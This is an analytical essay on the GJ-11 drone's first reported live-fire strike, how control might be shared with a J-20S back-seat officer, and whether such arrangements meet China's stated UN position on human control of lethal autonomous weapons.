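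CCTV disclosed the GJ-11's first live-fire strike on 9 November 2026. According to *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026), from CCTV's news service 央视新闻, the drone operators Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting worked closely with comrades and hit the target with the first round. Shi recalled that cloud was in the way and she had expected to land with the weapon still on board. After another circuit, they found the target and fired.

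The next morning, CCTV News (央视新闻) published a longer text that quotes Shi as saying "successfully pressed the launch button" (成功按下发射按钮). The first version had only "successfully launched". The rest of the quotation is nearly identical, so an editor probably reworded one of the versions. If the button press is described accurately, a human on the ground released the weapon, but the Chinese sentence has no subject, so it doesn't establish whether that person was Shi.

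Even so, Shi's account covers more of the steps of a strike than anything published about the J-20S. The crew were looking for a particular target, so someone had presumably assigned it beforehand. They had to find it themselves, probably with a camera, since cloud blocks cameras but not most radars. They did not fire until they had found it, and were prepared to return with the weapon unused.

CCTV does not report who approved the release. A supervisor may have given permission seconds before the shot, or the exercise plan may have allowed the crew to fire once they found the target. The "comrades" could include that supervisor or just be the people looking after the sensors and the radio link.

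Neither CCTV text gives the date of the strike, the target, the type of weapon or the distance, and neither mentions a crewed aircraft taking part. A week later, Global Times cited Zhang Xuefeng as saying the hit happened "in training", so the target was probably on a range. A commander can clear a range of people before an exercise, so approving a strike there is largely a matter of safety. In war, someone would also have to judge whether the target was military and who might be near it.

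When the US Air Force's Air Combat Command announced a missile test with the YFQ-44A against a digital target, it said the test emphasized "the retention of human oversight for weapon release", a step that CCTV left out. Air Combat Command didn't identify the human either, and "oversight" might mean supervision rather than approval of each shot.

### The crew in the control cabin

CCTV explicitly reports in its longer text that the drone's operators control the whole flight (全程) by issuing commands from inside the air-transportable cabin. Global Times also reports this.

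Shi and Fu completed their conversion training in five months. This may cover only the move to the GJ-11, because Shi says she first learned to fly a drone used mainly for reconnaissance. CCTV, however, presents the five months as the time they needed to go from outsiders to skilled operators. The operators had to master more than ten subjects, including aerodynamics, the drone's systems and its payload.

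Their sessions usually last more than six hours, and Shi says some last for days. TWZ notes that drones of this size can stay in the air much longer than crewed fighters. A J-20S crew would therefore most likely direct a GJ-11 for only part of its flight, while the cabin crew would handle take-off, landing and much of the journey.

One reason for the air force to involve a fighter is distance. Because the Earth is curved, a ground antenna has a direct line to a drone at 10,000 metres only out to roughly 410 kilometres. Beyond that, the cabin needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay its commands. Morris and colleagues consider this dependence on data links and satellites a weakness because an enemy could disrupt them. A J-20S flying 150 kilometres from the drone could send it commands directly. Flying the cabin to the front also shortens the link, so the mobile cabin and the J-20S partly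 address the same problem.

CCTV's texts also give the crewed aircraft a role in the attack. The one about Shi and Fu says that in combat a drone can fire guided weapons "under the guidance of" a crewed aircraft (在有人机的引导下). On the same morning, 央视新闻's *飞得远、打得准、突防强，攻击‑11能承担哪些特殊作战任务？* (2026) quoted Zhang as saying that a stealth fighter can clear a path through the air and "command" (指挥) the GJ-11 to hit high-value targets. Zhang didn't specify a two-seat fighter, and as a commentator he was describing a possible use. If the crew in the cabin really control the whole flight, the fighter's crew would be telling them what to attack rather than operating the drone.

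### No J-20S demonstration at Zhuhai

Before the December 2026 airshow, Zhang said it would be worth watching whether the GJ-11 would appear and fly in formation with fighters. The J-20S was not on the air force's list of flying displays, and at the full rehearsal on 4 December, J-20As flew after the air force's J-10 aerobatic team and a J-35A, another stealth fighter, according to *16th Airshow China holds full-scale rehearsal with J-20A, J-35A in spotlight* (Wang, 2026).

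Global Times' *Airshow China* (2026), a commentary published on the opening day, says that teaming "takes shape" at Zhuhai, with wingmen flying ahead of crewed fighters to suppress air defences and strike ground targets. This probably describes the idea behind the exhibits, though it is easy to misread as an account of a flying display. The commentary's list of highlights includes flights by the J-20A and the newly unveiled GJ-12, but no J-20S and no drone strike.

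The column by 环时枢密院十号 is similarly ambiguous. It says the air force has "publicly displayed" (公开展示) the J-20S and the J-16, which it describes as fighting alongside drones. The sentence claims only that the air force has displayed the aircraft, but it could be misread to mean that the air force has displayed a J-20S and drones fighting together.

The J-20S might be able to direct a strike even though this hasn't been publicly demonstrated. A prototype of the GJ-11 first flew in 2013, but TWZ believes the first official images of the real aircraft appeared in the November 2025 film. The air force could likewise have tested a J-20S with a drone for years without publishing anything.

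Other evidence suggests teaming is still immature. FlightGlobal reports that the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, surveyed Chinese academic papers and judged that the PLA had not fully realized crewed-uncrewed teaming. The institute judged that PLA thinking about drone swarms was probably further along. Academic papers are a poor guide to secret flight tests, but the finding is consistent with Song Zhongping's view that true wingmen do not yet exist.

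### Three ways to share control with the ground

A ground crew controlled the GJ-11 in its only publicly described strike. For an officer in a J-20S to direct such a strike, the ground crew would have to hand over control, share it, or keep it and act on the officer's requests. CCTV has not described a procedure for any of these. The hypothetical attack on the hill radar, with the fighter 150 kilometres from the coast, shows who would have authority over the strike in each case.

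In a full handover, the cabin crew transfer control of the drone to the fighter at an agreed point, perhaps one like the film's "position 6". The back-seat officer can then send the drone towards the radar, look through its camera and release the bomb. The officer would also authorize the strike, unless a commander had already approved an attack on that radar. The cabin crew might still see the camera picture, but if they noticed a bus beside the radar, they would have to warn the officer or take back control of the drone.

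A handover is the most demanding option for the J-20S because the fighter needs equipment to operate the drone and its weapons, and the officer needs some of the training that Shi and Fu received. The drone also needs a rule for what to do if the enemy shoots down the J-20S. Unless control returns to the cabin automatically, nobody might be able to stop an attack the officer had already ordered.

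With shared control, the cabin crew might fly the drone and watch its fuel while the officer operated the camera and the weapon. In that case the officer would release the bomb, but the cabin crew could prevent the attack by steering the drone away, so they would have a veto in practice even if no regulation gave them one.

Designers could formalize that veto by requiring both crews' consent before the drone drops anything. Either crew could then stop the attack, but so could an enemy who jammed either link. Each crew might also rely on the other to check the target. The officer might assume that the cabin crew had compared the radar's position with the list of forbidden places, while the cabin crew assumed that the officer had looked for civilians.

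If the officer can only make requests, authority stays on the ground. The officer names the hill radar, and the crew in the ground cabin decide whether to attack it or ask their commander. If they attack, they release the bomb themselves. A soldier calling for an air strike likewise chooses what to request but can't make the aircraft drop anything. Li describes the operator in the J-20S as assigning targets, but under this arrangement the operator would only be proposing them.

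Having the J-20S crew request strikes from the control cabin fits CCTV's description of the GJ-11 best, because the cabin crew can control the whole flight while a crewed aircraft guides the attack. This arrangement also relies least on capabilities the air force hasn't shown, since the fighter only needs a way to send a message. One short transmission could identify the target radar, which suits a stealth fighter that must limit its radio emissions. But the release command would still have to travel from the cabin to the drone, over the link most vulnerable to distance and jamming.

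The air force may eventually want the back-seat officer to do more than request drone strikes from a ground crew. A lone pilot can ask a ground crew to attack a radar, so requests alone would hardly justify a second seat. The officer has other work, including jamming and strike planning, but the emphasis on commanding drones makes more sense if the officer will eventually operate them or their weapons.

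The air force might also change the arrangement depending on the target. It could give the J-20S crew control of the drone for an attack on radars far from the ground control cabin, where the ground link is weak. The crew might only be able to request a strike on a command post in a city, which a senior commander would probably want to approve.

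## Whether the second seat would meet China's stated rule on human control

In what it has published about the J-20S, China's air force does not explain who may approve a drone's attack. But Chinese diplomats have set out a public position on human control of weapons, mostly at United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human. The rule is so loose that China could probably reconcile it with almost any use of the back seat, though having a second crew member watch the drones looks like a natural way to comply.

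### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

In April 2018, China gave the Geneva talks a list of five features that define a lethal autonomous weapon. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, pointed out that the definition was narrow. The same month, China's delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

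China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the five features to describe "unacceptable" weapons:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenarios and targets.
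5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China proposed banning weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* on the 2022 talks also describes the five as applying together. So a weapon that killed indiscriminately and that nobody could stop would not be banned if its software didn't learn. China's proposal adds that the features are "not limited to" these five, but requiring more features would narrow the ban further.

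Under the paper's rule, acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control", meaning that people can use them securely and reliably and can suspend them "at any time". The weapons must also comply with the basic principles of the laws of war, such as distinction (telling military targets from civilians), proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain) and precaution (taking care to avoid civilian harm).

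Some weapons fit neither description. A drone that nobody can recall for ten minutes fails the test for an acceptable weapon, but it may have only two or three of the features of an unacceptable one. China did not explain how it would treat such a drone.

China's other statements differ on whether humans must be able to stop the weapon. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) requires only that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". The ministry's submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), repeats that weapons must be under human control and that humans bear final responsibility, but doesn't mention suspension. China's *Working paper* (November 2025) adds no new test and still cites the 2021 position paper.

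The strictest wording comes from defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin, who said in March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control and criticized "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" (China Daily, 2026). But Jiang was answering a question about the American military's use of AI, not announcing a rule for the PLA.

### Testing the three kinds of order

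The back-seat officer might approve each weapon release, assign a target and leave the rest to the drone, or give it a broad mission. The ban that China proposed would not cover any of these arrangements. A GJ-11 with bombs is certainly lethal, but in each case a human gives it at least one order, and that order limits what it may attack. Nothing published suggests that the drone keeps learning in flight, and lacking that feature alone would be enough to exempt it.

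The conditions for an acceptable weapon are harder to meet. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which a GJ-11 attacks a radar on a hill while the J-20S stays 150 kilometres from the coast.

| Condition | Officer approves each release | Officer assigns the target | Officer gives a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always under human control | Met | Met if choosing the target counts as controlling the attack | Met only if limits set in advance count as control |
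| Humans can suspend it at any time | Met until the bomb drops | Met only if the drone breaks off when it loses contact | As for an assigned target, but the officer must also know what the drone is attacking |
| Distinction, proportionality and precaution | The officer can check just before release | The officer's check may be several minutes old | Depends on the software and the commander's limits |

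Having the officer approve each weapon release meets the rule most easily, because the attack stops if the link is lost. China presumably meant "at any time" to apply to the drone and not to a falling bomb, since a bomb dropped from a crewed aircraft may also be impossible to stop. Read literally, the phrase would rule out even approval of each release, because a bomb dropped from 10,000 metres falls for about 45 seconds and the officer may have no way to stop it.

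If the officer assigns the target, a GJ-11 that turns back when it loses contact passes. If it carries on to the hill, it fails the 2022 condition because nobody can suspend it any more. It could still pass the 2021 version if its designers had made a serious effort to protect the link. The jam-resistant antennas that Feihong's Deng Shuai described for the FH-97A might count as such an effort.

Compliance is most doubtful when the officer gives a mission order. If Jiang's remark about algorithms is a rule, the drone's attack on the lorry near the port probably breaks it. But China's 2022 paper describes autonomy as a way for weapons to carry out missions "assigned by human beings", and argues that automating some links of the "killing chain" need not make a weapon indiscriminate. On that view, the officer exercises human control by assigning the mission.

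A mission order would therefore probably satisfy China's rule as China interprets it, if someone could still recall the drone. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, reaches a similar conclusion about the rule in general in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Mako thinks China's position fits supervision "on the loop" better than human approval of every target, because China would ban only weapons that have all five features.

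Even the definition of autonomy is unclear when the order is this broad. If the "entire process of executing a task" includes the officer's order, no drone that a human sends on a mission can be fully autonomous. But if the task starts when the drone begins to search, a GJ-11 that receives nothing more from the officer might be fully autonomous. In 2022 China encouraged negotiators to develop more specific criteria for autonomy, but its 2025 papers don't include any.

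### A sharper line from Geneva

The Geneva talks have produced a clearer distinction between an assigned target and a mission. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained in September 2026 that a "specific group of targets" in the draft text means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system picks objects from it, the system counts as an autonomous weapon under the draft text.

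By this test, an officer who assigns the hill radar has chosen the target, while an officer who assigns "radars along this coast" leaves the drone to choose from a class. The chair also said that the text depends on what a system can do. A GJ-11 that could pick targets from a class might therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if the officer approved every release.

The draft's requirements for human control apply to a drone that is an autonomous weapon in this sense, though the drone isn't illegal for that reason alone. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that these requirements included oversight by a "responsible chain of command", an ability to deactivate the weapon and a rule that only humans may change its targets. The rule on targets would matter for the lorry, because the software switches to it from the hill without human approval. Turkey, however, said for the record that it understood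 the text to allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a human had already authorized.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting, so China did not block it. On 21 November, 128 states agreed to draw up an international instrument within two years, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states left open whether it would be binding. A year earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said it would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Until a binding instrument exists, the air force has to follow the existing laws of war, but China's more specific conditions are only its stated policy.

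### Any human will do

China's rule requires human control but doesn't specify who must exercise it. The GJ-11's crew in the control cabin could satisfy it, and so could the lone pilot of a J-20A, so compliance doesn't require a second seat. Adding one wouldn't guarantee compliance either, because an officer in the back of a J-20S can't suspend a drone that no longer receives messages.

The principle that humans bear final responsibility doesn't specify who must decide on a strike either. Under it, someone must answer for a bad strike, but that person could be a commander who approved strikes along the whole stretch of coast before take-off and never saw the lorry.

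Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the J-20S would meet the rule. China's 2022 paper leaves each country to decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires China to review new weapons for legality, but Mako points out in an article for the Lieber Institute that China reveals very little about those reviews. Its public statements would look the same whether the air force had written a strict procedure for the J-20S or none at all.

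AVIC's statements, the J-20S designers' remarks, and the CCTV and Global Times reports on the back-seat officer explain the second seat by workload and teamwork. None of them mentions the rule, and Mako doesn't mention the J-20S. The omission is slightly surprising, since the government keeps calling for human control and could easily point to the extra person on board. Perhaps the people who promote fighters and the people who negotiate in Geneva write for different audiences. The omission doesn't show that the air force ignores the rule, but any claim that China added the second seat to comply with it would be a guess.

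### How much control one officer could exercise

An officer in the J-20S has some advantages over a distant ground crew, including a shorter signal delay. If the ground crew's control cabin needs a satellite in high orbit to reach the drone, each message travels about 72,000 kilometres, which takes roughly a quarter of a second, so a picture and the reply to it take about half a second. Over the 150 kilometres between the drone and the J-20S, the same exchange takes a thousandth of a second.

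But half a second hardly matters if a person needs several seconds to judge the picture, so the bigger advantage is not depending on a satellite. The officer can also use the fighter's own sensors to see which other aircraft are nearby, and doesn't have to fly the jet.

The ground crew have advantages too. They are not under fire unless the enemy has found their cabin, and they can have a supervisor or legal adviser beside them. The back-seat officer has other duties and sees the radar site only through the drone's sensors. If the camera is pointing at the antenna, the officer won't know about a bus just outside the picture.

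In the French experiment by Hurault and colleagues, aircrew still got 25% of their answers wrong after practice, which gives some idea of how much a human check would help. Suppose that a J-20S officer does equally well, and that drones propose 1,000 targets, of which 900 are legitimate. If the officer's mistakes are spread evenly, the officer will approve 675 legitimate targets and 25 wrong ones. The check would prevent three-quarters of the mistaken attacks, but would also reject 225 legitimate targets.

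At the 48% error rate that the same participants had before practising, the officer would approve 468 good targets and 48 bad ones. Just over 9% of the approved attacks would be mistakes, compared with 10% if nobody checked. The officer would reject about half of all targets, almost at random. Either officer could satisfy China's requirement for human control, which sets no standard of accuracy. The 2022 paper's demand for "comprehensive and systematic training" is the closest it comes to setting one.

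These figures are rough because the experiment's task was simpler than approving a strike. An officer whose drones have been right all morning might also check less carefully than the participants did.

Several drones make the problem worse because their requests can overlap. If three drones each send one request at a random moment in every 90 seconds, and the officer needs six seconds for each, as the practised aircrew did, about one request in eight arrives while the officer is still handling another. With eight drones, the share is nearly two in five, and queues would raise it further. The officer's other duties would add to the delay.

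If the drone attacks unless the officer objects, and the officer answers too late, the drone bombs a target nobody has checked. The attack might well still meet China's condition, because the officer had a working button to suspend the drone "at any time".

Some governments doubt that a human can always intervene usefully in so short a time. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to be able to "intervene meaningfully". This example is much closer to a partner drone fighting enemy aircraft than to one bombing a ground radar.

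At the same session, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argued that humans must control a weapon's effects in each attack but don't necessarily need to control the weapon directly. It wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. An air-defence radar clearly qualifies, and a commander could also restrict the weapon to a small search area and a short time window. For a GJ-11 attacking such radars, those limits might protect civilians better than an overworked officer approving strikes by eight drones.
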